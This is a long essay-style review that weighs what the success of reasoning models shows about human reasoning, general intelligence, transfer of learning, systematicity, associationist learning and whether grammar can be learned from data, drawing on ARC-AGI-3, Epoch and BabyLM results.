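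In these studies, the closest likeness between a chain of thought and human reasoning is that both use written notes, with much of the computation between notes happening in some other form. A person who writes 168 on paper no longer has to hold it in mind while working out 9 × 15, and a model that writes 168 can consult it in later passes.

### Whether thought is inner speech

People and models both give plausible reasons that leave out what influenced them, and both draw on a common stock of explanations. This similarity is real, but it is little evidence that they reach answers in the same way. Models learned those explanations from human text, which contains many examples of people giving sensible reasons for choices they made on other grounds. The same thing would also happen in almost any system that learns to explain a task separately from learning to do it.

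The models' success gives little support to the idea that human thought is inner speech, because a system can learn from what people wrote whether or not they thought in sentences. The patients with aphasia are direct evidence that adults can do some difficult reasoning without inner speech.

Rothschild's more cautious claim, that language can unlock general reasoning, is compatible with all of this. Both patients lost their language after decades of using it, and Kean and colleagues allow that language helps people to acquire abstract ideas. Scans of adults can't show whether a person could learn to reason as well without ever having had a language.

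## What the success shows about general intelligence

The patients who had lost most of their language still scored far above average on visual pattern puzzles, so one human ability can survive the loss of another. Among healthy people, however, abilities tend to go together. Someone who is good at number puzzles, for example, usually knows more words than average. Psychologists call whatever lies behind this pattern general intelligence. AI researchers use the same phrase for the ability to do many different kinds of task, so whether reasoning models have general intelligence depends partly on the definition.

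### Four definitions

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people's scores on very different mental tests nearly always correlate positively. He attributed this to a single general ability, which he called g. Researchers measure g with the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between people. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that this sum typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation, and that the g from one set of tests correlates above 0.95 with the g from another. Someone who beats most people on one test will therefore probably beat most people on the next. But g only ranks people against each other and does not measure how much any of them can do.

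Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a definition in 2007 that applies to any agent, human or not. They defined intelligence as success at reaching goals, averaged over every environment a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = sum over all μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

V(π, μ) is agent π's expected reward in environment μ, between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment. An environment with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program, so an agent can score well and still fail completely in some complicated environments. Nobody can calculate the exact score, because no program can compute K for every environment. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that the ranking of agents depends on the programming language used to measure K.

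François Chollet, an AI researcher, objected in 2019 that high scores show skill, which developers can buy with enough training. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. In simplified form:

intelligence ≈ average over tasks of (skill reached × difficulty of generalizing) / (built-in knowledge + experience)

Suppose two players with the same starting knowledge reach the same level at an unfamiliar board game, one after 5 games and the other after 5,000. By this definition, the first is far more intelligent. A generally intelligent system should learn almost any new task quickly, and a system's results on tasks it has practised show very little about whether it can do that.

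In 2025 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took ten abilities from a standard psychological theory, including mathematics, working memory and visual processing, and weighted them equally. GPT-5 scored 57%, with full marks for mathematics but none for storing new long-term memories. Under this definition, a serious gap in any one ability disqualifies a system.

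A proof of the Riemann hypothesis adds little evidence of general intelligence under any of these definitions. A single achievement by one system can't show how scores on different tests correlate. Legg and Hutter's scale gives very little weight to complicated environments such as research mathematics, and GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics on Hendrycks's scale. Under Chollet's definition, the significance of the proof depends on how much related practice the model had.

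### Why one factor need not be one mechanism

Imagine four AI systems, each a bundle of three programs that share no code: a calculator, a dictionary and a chess engine. Each year the developer had more money and improved all three. These are their invented scores:

| System | Arithmetic | Vocabulary | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| 2022 | 40 | 45 | 35 |
| 2023 | 60 | 65 | 55 |
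| 2024 | 80 | 80 | 85 |

Every pair of columns has a correlation above 0.99, and a single factor accounts for more than 99% of the variation. The factor is real, but it reflects the developer's budget. Each system consists of three separate programs, with no general component.

Systems can also share a general reasoning ability without their scores revealing a factor. If all four systems were copies of a single all-purpose reasoner, they would get the same scores, and there would be no factor to find because factors are drawn from differences between systems.

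In 1916, the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson made a similar point about people. If a mind has thousands of small, independent abilities and each test draws on a random half of them, any two tests will share about half the abilities they use. Their scores will then have a correlation of about 0.5. With ten such tests, the main factor accounts for (1 + 9 × 0.5)/10, or 55% of the variation. That is within the range psychologists find, although the minds in this example have no general ability.

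According to a more recent theory, mutualism, abilities start out separate but help each other grow. For example, reading builds vocabulary, and a larger vocabulary makes reading easier. Spearman, by contrast, thought of g as a kind of mental energy, and later psychologists have identified it with fast processing or with a particular brain network. Krakauer explains that the statistical pattern is well established, but that whether one capacity causes it is a separate question.

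In 2018 Alexandra Woolgar and colleagues reported on 80 people with localized brain damage. People with more damage to the multiple demand network, a set of areas active in many kinds of difficult task, were worse at solving unfamiliar problems. Damage to the language network did not have this effect. This is better evidence of a shared mechanism in people than any correlation between tests, although the areas in the network may still do different jobs.

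### The factor in language models

There are now enough language models for researchers to analyse their test scores as they would people's. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models on 12 tests. A general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation, but fitting the data well also required a second, weaker factor for knowledge, reading and writing. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a single factor that accounted for 75% across 156 models and 10 tests. Krakauer had complete data on five tests for only 19 models, and his main factor accounted for 90%.

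Burnell and colleagues reached a different result with 29 models in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023). They found three correlated factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. As *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes, the comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of a model's number of weights.

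These factors are mostly larger than the human one, but the comparison is misleading. Krakauer's models range from Llama 2, released in 2023, to the early reasoning models, which did better at nearly everything. If psychologists tested a group that ranged from toddlers to graduates, one factor would account for most of the variation in their scores too. Differences in model size and amount of training could have the same effect as the budget in the invented example. Models also learn from overlapping text, and their developers try to improve scores on the same well-known tests. Ilić and Gignac concluded that "achievement" is a better name than "intelligence" for what the factor measures.

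Krakauer also divided models by release date and reports that the general factor shrank when reasoning models appeared. On four tests, it accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards. He suggests that reasoning models gained in deep search while others were better at broad recall. The evidence is very weak, as he partly acknowledges. Random scores for four models on four tests would usually produce a main factor that accounts for roughly 60% of the variation, so it's impossible to tell from the 64% figure whether a general factor was still there.

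These studies show that a strong common factor can appear across systems that nobody built around a general ability. This makes explanations such as Thomson's more credible as accounts of human intelligence, but does not prove them. None of the studies can show whether a single model has one general mechanism.

### Whether the tasks needed general intelligence

Many people who call reasoning models generally intelligent do not rely on correlations at all. They argue from what the models do:

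1. Finding new proofs, writing large programs and discussing almost any subject require general intelligence.
2. Reasoning models do these things.
3. So reasoning models have general intelligence.

The argument is valid, and its second premise is true. The main objection is that the models' success refutes the first premise, because it shows that the tasks required less intelligence than people thought.

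In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter predicted that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might refuse a game because it preferred to talk about poetry. IBM's Deep Blue, which could not hold a conversation, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a game in 1996 and in a match in 1997. After the 1996 win, Hofstadter told The New York Times that he used to think chess required thought and now realized it didn't. He said Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, but a machine could play chess without deep thinking.

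Hofstadter was right to give up the premise that chess needs general intelligence. There was evidence against it besides Deep Blue's victory. Engineers knew that Deep Blue relied mainly on searching about 200 million positions a second, and that it could do nothing but play chess.

In 2023, Stephen Wolfram, the physicist and software developer, similarly concluded from ChatGPT's success that writing an essay is "computationally shallower" than people had thought. The network was poor at long step-by-step calculations that ordinary computers had done for decades, so he reasoned that essays could not depend on such calculations. His argument does not apply to the new proofs, because reasoning models can do long calculations by writing down the steps.

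The objection that a task didn't require intelligence becomes untestable when the only evidence for it is that a machine completed the task. If every task a machine completes is reclassified as easy, no result could be evidence that a machine has general intelligence. The same rule would undermine the evidence for intelligence in people. We credit mathematicians with intelligence partly because of their proofs, and if proofs don't require intelligence, they aren't evidence of it in mathematicians either.

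To avoid this, a sceptic has to say what narrower ability explains the success and where that ability will fail. Marcus (2026) did so in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, on the day the model set a record on a test of general reasoning. He called the result impressive but suspected that the model would do best where answers can be verified and would have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. This prediction could turn out to be wrong, unlike a claim that every solved task was easy.

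### The case for breadth

A narrow ability explains success at one task better than it explains success at many. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a 2026 comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and two colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, start from the common idea that a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can. They conclude that "by reasonable standards" such systems already exist (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*).

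They point out that nobody demands perfection, or expertise in every field, before crediting a person with general intelligence. They also cite the Turing test, in which a judge chats by text with a person and a machine and decides which is which. In a 2025 experiment at their university, judges took GPT-4.5 for the person in 73% of five-minute conversations when it was instructed to play a human character.

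Success across many unrelated tasks is stronger evidence of general intelligence than success at one, because each task would need its own shortcut. If ten tasks each had an independent 50% chance of being solvable by a shortcut, the chance that all ten were would be about 1 in 1,000. The tasks are not actually independent, because models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which contains help with all of them. Breadth is therefore weaker evidence than this calculation suggests.

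Critics also object that the comparison treats both people and models as black boxes, even though engineers designed the models and know that they work by predicting tokens. This objection is weaker because it rests on the redescription fallacy of equating a network with its training objective. Also, the claim in Nature is about what models can do, which researchers can establish without knowing how the models do it.

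### Learning unfamiliar games

Chollet designed the ARC puzzles to test how efficiently a system learns, which is a harder standard than breadth alone. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. In March 2026 it replaced the fixed puzzles with games in a new version, ARC-AGI-3. Each game puts the player in a simple moving world without instructions, and the player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The games require only basic concepts, and people have solved all of them.

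Models did very badly on ARC-AGI-3 at first. *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, by the blogger ddxgz, gives scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.6 reached 7.8% in the summer, a score that The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called scandalous for a model so good at research mathematics.

Some of that failure came from the test's setup. Linguists distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance, which is what someone does on a given occasion and can understate that ability. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes tests in which GPT-5.6 could keep its earlier reasoning and condense it when it grew too long. With these settings, GPT-5.6 completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official list had got past the first.

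In September, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, reported that the new model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when it could also keep its reasoning. Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The 99.9% score is the fairer comparison with people, because people remember what they were thinking a moment ago. Astra turned each game into compact logical rules, written in its own shorthand. Marcus, who has argued for years that AI needs symbolic models of the world, felt vindicated by this.

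Astra is therefore more efficient within a game than most people. But Chollet's formula also divides by what a player knew beforehand, which counting actions doesn't measure. Astra had learned from far more text than anyone could read, and its developers knew what kind of game to expect because some of the games were public. People also bring years of experience, including with video games. Nobody has measured either side's earlier experience in the way the formula requires, so the result is strong evidence that models can handle unfamiliar games but weaker evidence that they learn as efficiently as people overall.

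Scores on the older fixed puzzles have also risen quickly. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning entry in the annual ARC-AGI-2 contest scored 91%, up from 24% the year before. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 87% on the contest's public ranking. Several copies of a language model each write and test programs to transform the grids, and another copy inspects and revises their answers. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary choices of design and training rather than to any single component. Performance that looks general from outside can therefore come from a combination of parts, much as Thomson suggested for people.

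A model may also produce the right answer without grasping the intended concept. In 2025 Melanie Mitchell and colleagues gave reasoning models simpler ARC-style puzzles and asked them to state the rule as well as produce the grid. Some models matched people's accuracy, but their rules relied more often than people's on superficial features, such as the numbers that encoded the colours, and captured the intended concept far less often. This is only moderate evidence of a difference between models and people, because a model may not have used the rule it stated. Still, it suggests that an ARC score can overstate how well a model has grasped a concept.

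### Where performance is uneven

Marcus's prediction about open-ended work has held up fairly well so far. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) judged the models' work by the standard they expect of human colleagues. The best models in October met about two-thirds of the requirements. Hong and colleagues give three reasons why scores on ordinary benchmarks can differ from ability at real work. Benchmarks often measure progress over earlier AI instead of comparing models with people, they are often limited to tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on them.

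In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models recycled existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

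The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, are about level on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks, but Astra averaged 65% on the real tasks, 17 percentage points below Fable. An overall score that separates strong models from weak ones may not distinguish well between the strongest, much as height is a poor guide to who is best on a professional basketball team. Their predecessors also differed by field. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software.

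In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended tasks. They had leading models do AI research and write papers about it, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers.

None of this shows that the models lack general intelligence in the sense used in the Nature comment. Most adults could not do an Epoch researcher's job or write a publishable paper on AI, and people's abilities are uneven too. But the models combine strengths and weaknesses in an unusual way. A person who could contribute a key idea to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would almost certainly be able to tell which of her findings mattered. Employers can learn a lot about a person from a few tests because human abilities are correlated. The correlations are different in models, so a brilliant result in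 one field is a much poorer guide to what a model can do in another.

Mitchell draws a stronger conclusion in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). She describes AI as a kind of "alien intelligence" that works by non-human mechanisms, and argues that researchers should study it as psychologists study babies and animals. She recalls Clever Hans, a horse in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out correct answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed whenever the questioner did not know the answer. The horse had been watching for tiny movements that people made when he reached the right number.

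The lesson is to vary the conditions until the rival explanations predict different results. This is sound advice, but it does not always favour the sceptics. No one could have given a model unintended hints to a proof that no one knew. The Epoch and ARC results are a better reason to think that models have a different mix of abilities from people, which is compatible with a good deal of generality.

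### Whether training in one field helps in others

Developers reward reasoning models mainly on problems with checkable answers, especially in mathematics and code. The gap in performance between checkable and open-ended work suggests that this training doesn't help equally with all tasks. If it improved a truly general ability, the benefits should appear in all of them.

Controlled experiments support this. Viraat Aryabumi and colleagues found in 2024 that adding code to a model's pretraining data improved its reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8% and its knowledge of the world by about 4%, compared with training on text alone. Training on code therefore helps modestly with other tasks.

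In 2025 Maggie Huan and colleagues examined more than 20 open reasoning models and found that most of those that had improved at mathematics had not made similar gains in other fields. They then trained the same model, with 14 billion weights, on mathematics alone by two methods. Reinforcement learning produced gains that spread to other kinds of task, while training it to imitate worked solutions often made it lose abilities it had before. Whether learning mathematics helps a model elsewhere therefore depends on how it learns, which is hard to explain if mathematics draws on one general faculty.

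Transfer also depends on how familiar the other field is to the model. Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues used reinforcement learning in six areas and found that training in one area readily improved performance in mathematics, code and science, which are common in pretraining text. Performance on logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables improved little unless the model trained on them directly. The models in these experiments were much smaller than today's best, and broader training may transfer further.

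People would not do very well on this test either, so if narrow transfer ruled out general intelligence, it would rule it out in people too. In 1901 Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth trained people to estimate the areas of rectangles and found that they improved much less on other shapes and sizes. More than a century later, Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet reviewed studies of chess lessons for children and found little sign that the lessons improved mathematics when the comparison group had an equally engaging activity.

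The partial transfer found in models is closer to mutualism than to Spearman's mental energy. Learning one skill makes some others, mostly related ones, easier to learn, and after enough training on enough subjects the scores rise together. This process can produce a common factor in the scores even if no single faculty underlies them. To find out how much of human g arises this way, psychologists would have to follow children's separate abilities as they grow and test whether gains in one come before gains in another.

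## What the success shows about how people learn

A neural network starts with random weights and can do nothing useful until training adjusts them. For decades, many philosophers and psychologists argued that such gradual adjustment could never produce structured thought, so people must learn in some other way or be born with much of the structure. The success of reasoning models refutes some of these arguments, but it is much weaker evidence that people learn as the models do.

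### The argument from systematicity

The best-known of these arguments dates from 1988 and comes from Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. It starts from systematicity, the fact that the ability to think or say one thing brings with it the ability to think or say certain others. A tourist with a phrase book might learn to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat, but have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers never have gaps like this. The argument runs as follows:

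1. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, and the same goes for countless other pairs of thoughts.
2. This is no accident, so a theory of the mind has to explain it.
3. The explanation is that both thoughts consist of the same parts in different arrangements, and that thinking operates on those parts.
4. The states of a network have no such parts, unless the network implements a symbol system.
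5. So the mind is not a network at the level of thought, though a network might be the machinery that runs its symbol system.

Earlier arguments assumed that people can understand infinitely many sentences, which defenders of networks could deny. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) explains that systematicity leads to the same conclusion from a weaker assumption.

Critics attacked the third and fourth premises. Kenneth Aizawa replied that symbols do not guarantee systematicity either, as *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts. A Turing machine could have symbols for John, Mary and loving, but run a program that only ever writes "John loves Mary". In *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* (1990), Chater and Oaksford denied the fourth premise, citing many attempts to give networks structured representations. But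 researchers had designed that structure themselves, and it was unclear whether a network could learn it.

### Structure that networks learn

Recent language models seem to learn it. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) provides the evidence. If a network represented a sentence by only adding its words' lists of numbers together, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would come out the same. Paul Smolensky, one of the researchers, had proposed a solution decades earlier. Each role in the sentence also gets a list of numbers, and the network multiplies every number in a word's list by every number in its role's list before adding the results.

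Suppose "cats" is (2, 1), "dogs" is (1, 3), the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1). Leaving out the verb, the two methods give:

| Sentence | Adding the words | Combining words with roles first |
|---|---|---|
| Cats chase dogs | (3, 4) | (2, 1) above (1, 3) |
| Dogs chase cats | (3, 4) | (1, 2) above (3, 1) |

McCoy and colleagues found something close to this scheme in seven language models, although nobody had built it in. When they replaced a model's internal numbers with numbers calculated from a formula of this type, its behaviour usually changed little. They could also edit a model's internal representation of a sentence. After one of OpenAI's open models read "The spy helped the clever poet", they changed the role of "clever", and the model responded as if the spy were clever. Across 31 types of edit, the average success rate was about 90%.

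The network might still have stored each combination, such as "scientist as subject", as a separate item. Fodor and Pylyshyn had criticized a proposal of Hinton's for doing this, because nothing would then connect John the lover with John the loved. To test whether the network did this, McCoy and colleagues fitted their formula without any sentences that had certain words in certain roles. In most tasks, though not arithmetic, the formula still worked well on the missing combinations. It could not have done so if the network had stored each one separately.

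These results undermine the fourth premise as a claim about what networks can learn. Fodor and Pylyshyn's defenders can still say that networks succeed only by implementing symbolic rules. McCoy and colleagues think this goes too far, because the networks match a symbol system only approximately. The 10% of edits that failed are weak evidence that the match is approximate, since the researchers' method may be imperfect. Better evidence comes from a program they trained to reconstruct sentences from the open model's internal numbers. It was right 71% of the time with the model's own numbers, but 96% with the tidier numbers from the formula. The model therefore seems to have a symbolic structure, but only an approximate one.

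Even if the networks implemented a symbol system exactly, they would have acquired it through training, which matters more for a theory of learning. They may have needed text written by people, since natural language is already a symbol system. This fits Rothschild's view that language can unlock general reasoning.

### Whether systematicity still needs explaining

Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) argue in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* that networks have not met the challenge, because a network can behave systematically without explaining why minds are systematic. They imagine a language with only four sentences. Its speakers could store the sentences as a list and behave perfectly systematically, but the list would not explain why every speaker knows all four and nobody knows just three. They argue that symbol systems explain this by default, because leaving out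 a sentence would require an extra rule.

Training may strongly favour reusable parts in a network, because a network that reuses what it has learned about a word can predict far more sentences than one that learns each sentence separately. Finding such parts in a trained network does not show that the network had to develop them, but the advantage of reuse would explain why minds that learn tend to be systematic. Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted an explanation of why minds must be systematic, but their evidence about people does not clearly show more than a tendency.

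Goodale and Mascarenhas also tested a small transformer that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni had presented in 2023 as matching human systematicity. It had learned from many tiny invented languages, in which some words stand for coloured discs and others for operations such as "repeat three times". It got 51 of 100 new expressions right every time, 25 wrong every time, and the rest right only some of the time. It also could not learn a word for "repeat nine times", because its training had included only results with two to eight discs.

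These failures show that a transformer does not automatically become systematic, even when its training is designed to make it so. They are weak evidence about today's largest models, which learn from far more varied material. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would do better on their new expressions, but they did not test this.

### Learning from a single event

In his version of the argument, Peter Carruthers denies that networks could explain either structured thinking or "one-shot learning", which is learning from a single example (quoted in Rothschild 2026, *The New Associationism*). *The cognitive functions of language* (Carruthers 2002) uses apes to connect the two abilities. A chimpanzee has to keep track of who is friends with whom, who has recently groomed whom and who has fallen out, all of which keeps changing. To learn from one quarrel, it needs separate representations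 of the individuals and their relationships, so that it can update a relationship without changing how it represents the individuals. If networks have no separable parts and learn only through many small adjustments, they cannot explain this ability.

Language models give no reason to doubt that such learning needs separable parts, and the work of McCoy and colleagues suggests that the models have them. But the claim that networks can learn only slowly does not hold. If someone tells a model that Ann has quarrelled with Bill, it can immediately use this in a seating plan, without any change to its weights. It loses the information when the text is gone, unless other software saves it, whereas a chimpanzee remembers a quarrel the next day. Gradual training can therefore produce a system that picks up new facts at once, but this does not explain how one event leaves a lasting memory.

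### One way of learning for many tasks

Rothschild (2026) asks what we could learn about human learning from today's AI systems if they turn out to be useful models of it. He leaves it to psychology and neuroscience to establish whether they are. He accepts that they learn from far more data than people do, use algorithms with no known counterpart in the brain and make mistakes that people do not. But nobody has a well-developed theory of how people learn to speak, reason or recognize objects, so he regards machines that learn to do similar things as a natural provisional model.

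His answer is a modest form of associationism, the view that learning consists of forming and adjusting associations through experience. Pavlov's dogs, for example, came to associate a bell with food. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a rule for such learning, which for a single signal amounts to:

new expectation = old expectation + rate × (what happened − old expectation)

Suppose a dog's expectation of food after the bell is 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the learning rate is 0.2. If food arrives, the expectation rises to 0.6, and after the next meal to 0.68. The steps get smaller as the error shrinks.

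Neural networks also learn by making small corrections that reduce error. In supervised learning, the simplest case, people supply the right answers, for instance by labelling photographs "cat" or "not cat". Rothschild argues that many breakthroughs in AI came from finding ways to do without such labels. For a language model, the right answer is the next word in the text. To train an image generator, developers add random noise to a picture and have the network predict the noise. The result of a chess game is known only at the end, so a chess program learns to predict it from each position and corrects earlier predictions to fit later ones. If it rates one position at 0.5 and the next at 0.7, it raises the first rating slightly.

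Rothschild concludes that AI supports two associationist ideas: that learning is gradual and driven by error, and that the same mechanism works in very different domains. Other theories also describe all learning uniformly. On Bayesian accounts, for example, people always learn by updating the probabilities of hypotheses, but they need a different set of hypotheses for each subject. Rothschild's claim is stronger, because neural networks use the same basic learning rule for language, vision and games.

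Reasoning models fit this account less neatly than he suggests. A common training method compares each attempt's reward with the average for a group of attempts, without predicting how any attempt will turn out. This is still associationist, because it resembles operant conditioning, in which animals repeat actions that bring rewards. But the model gets one score for a whole attempt and no correction for each step.

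Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, denies that supervised learning occurs in nature, remarking that squirrels don't go to school. Rothschild replies that nature may provide the answers through experience, since each moment can correct the brain's prediction of it. He cites evidence that dopamine signals in mammals track the difference between expected and actual rewards, much as the chess program's learning rule does. Such evidence about brains better supports the claim that AI is a good model of human learning than anything a machine achieves.

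The spread of one learning method through AI is only weak evidence that people have a single learning mechanism. Engineers prefer methods that work well on their chips, and they would probably have adopted this one no matter how brains learn. But the method's success answers the objection that associationist learning is too weak to produce complex abilities. Rothschild thinks this is perhaps the strongest support AI gives associationism.

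### Three limits, and Buckner's empiricism

Rothschild limits his conclusion in three ways. First, he distinguishes how a model is trained from how it works once trained. Its weights change gradually during training, but they stay fixed while it works on a proof, proposing steps, checking them and abandoning some. He writes that what associationist training produces "is not itself associationist". People might likewise learn to reason through gradual association, even though reasoning itself works quite differently.

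He also stresses architecture. Many image-recognition networks apply the same small detectors to every part of a picture, so a network that has learned to recognize an edge in one corner can recognize it anywhere. Engineers designed this structure, as they did the attention mechanism in transformers, and both go well beyond anything earlier associationists had in mind. If the brain depends on comparable structures, a general learning rule only partly explains how people learn.

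Rothschild's last limit concerns empiricism, the view that knowledge comes from experience and is not innate. A learning mechanism that works in every domain could still have innate help in some of them. Developmental psychologists have evidence that children are predisposed to learn about number, space and the behaviour of agents in particular ways, and Rothschild thinks the success of AI does not undermine that evidence.

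Cameron Buckner makes a stronger case for empiricism in his 2023 book *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*. His empiricism allows for innate faculties such as perception, memory, imagination and attention, provided that they work across many subjects and contain no built-in knowledge of any. He argues that philosophers such as John Locke and David Hume relied on such faculties, and that neural networks with similar components show how a mind could get abstract knowledge from experience.

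Rothschild agrees that the success of AI is evidence for general learning mechanisms, but he does not agree that it settles how much innate, specialized structure people have. He mentions a proposal by Cecilia Heyes and colleagues that could reconcile much of the evidence. They suggest that evolution has mainly specialized outer processes such as perception and attention, and has left the central mechanisms of learning general. For example, newborns tend to look towards patterns that resemble faces. This gives them plenty of practice with faces, from which a general mechanism might learn the rest.

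Buckner's case is a good reply to the claim that general faculties could never be enough. It is less convincing as an account of how people learn, because a machine can use extra data to make up for a lack of innate help. It is a separate question whether a general learner could manage with the experience a child has, and researchers have studied this most closely for language.

### Whether grammar can be learned from data

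In 1957 the linguist Noam Chomsky pointed out that "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is nonsense but grammatical, while the same words in reverse order are ungrammatical. A statistical model of the time might have assigned both the same low probability. For decades, many linguists believed that nobody could learn the rules of grammar from statistical patterns alone.

Language models have made this position untenable. Millière and Buckner describe tests in which a model is given "The keys to the cabinet" and must choose between "is" and "are". Modern models generally pick "are", although the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. Some do so even after training only on text in which every verb is right next to its subject, so they cannot simply have memorized similar sentences.

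Chomsky's argument from the poverty of the stimulus is a separate claim about what children can learn from the language they hear. A child who hears "The dog is hungry" and "Is the dog hungry?" could infer that questions are formed by moving either the first "is" or the main clause's "is" to the front. The first rule would turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" Children very rarely make this mistake, although they seldom hear sentences that would show the first rule is wrong, and adults rarely correct their grammar. Chomsky inferred that children are born with constraints that lead them to the correct kind of rule.

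The psychologist Steven Piantadosi rejected Chomsky's whole approach in a 2023 paper, *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*. He argued that the models learn grammar and meaning together by predicting text, with no grammatical principles built in. They also produce fluent language, and no theory in Chomsky's tradition had enabled a machine to produce it. He concluded that the models are better theories of language than those of Chomsky's followers.

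Jordan Kodner, Sarah Payne and Jeffrey Heinz replied that the models are trained on far more language than any child hears, so their success does not show that children could learn grammar without innate constraints. They are right, so Piantadosi's case counts only against the stronger claim that nobody could learn grammar from data. Another linguist, Roni Katzir, added that a system can produce good sentences without explaining why human languages have the structure they do.

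Chomsky objected that language models could learn languages impossible for humans just as easily as real ones. Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this in 2024 by training small models on English and on distorted versions of it. In one version, the marker showing whether a verb is singular or plural came four words after the verb. The models learned ordinary English more efficiently. This counts against Chomsky's objection, but some of the distortions, such as shuffling the words at random, would make a language harder for almost any learner.

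### Training on as many words as a child hears

Estimates based on day-long recordings suggest that children hear roughly two to seven million words a year. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, or around 11 trillion words. At seven million words a year, a child would need about 1.6 million years to hear that many.

| Learner | Words heard or read |
|---|---|
| Child by age 5 | 10–35 million |
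| Child by age 12 | 24–84 million |
| Model in BabyLM's smaller category | up to 10 million |
| Model in BabyLM's larger category | up to 100 million |
| Llama 3.1 | about 11 trillion |

BabyLM is an annual contest, started in 2023, to train language models on roughly as many words as a child hears. It began with English, and *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a new category that also covers Dutch and Chinese.

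The results show that a model can learn much of English grammar from about as many words as a child encounters. One test uses pairs of nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not, and checks which the model assigns a higher probability to. The 2024 winner was right on about 86% of pairs after training on 100 million words, and on about 81% after 10 million. Individual people agree with the expected answers about 89% of the time. But the winning model trained on 100 million words scored only about 58% on a test of basic knowledge about the world, where guessing gives 50%. Grammar therefore seems to require much less text than the other things language models learn.

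The comparison with children is still rough. According to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), models may go through their text up to ten times, so a model in the larger category can process a billion words. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) reports that only 39% of the text in the first contest was the kind children might plausibly encounter. It also cites a finding that training on speech addressed to children did not consistently improve grammar learning in English, French or German. But children can see what people are talking about and get replies when they speak, while most of these models have only text.

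A high average score on grammar also doesn't refute Chomsky's argument, which rests on particular constructions. In 2023 Aditya Yedetore and colleagues trained networks on fewer than ten million words of transcribed speech to children, then tested whether they had learned the rule for forming questions. The networks learned the surface patterns well, but their questions fitted an incorrect rule based on word order better than the correct one. This gives Chomsky some support, though the networks could also have failed because transcripts leave out something children learn from.

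*Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) raises the further problem that what a model learns from so little data depends mainly on the biases of its architecture and training method. A failure may therefore mean only that the network had unsuitable biases. A success would not show that a learner needs no innate structure either, because the network's design provides some. But transformers also work well on images, so their design is not specific to grammar. If they learned the crucial constructions from what children hear, that would be good evidence that children do not need innate knowledge of grammar, even if they need other innate biases.

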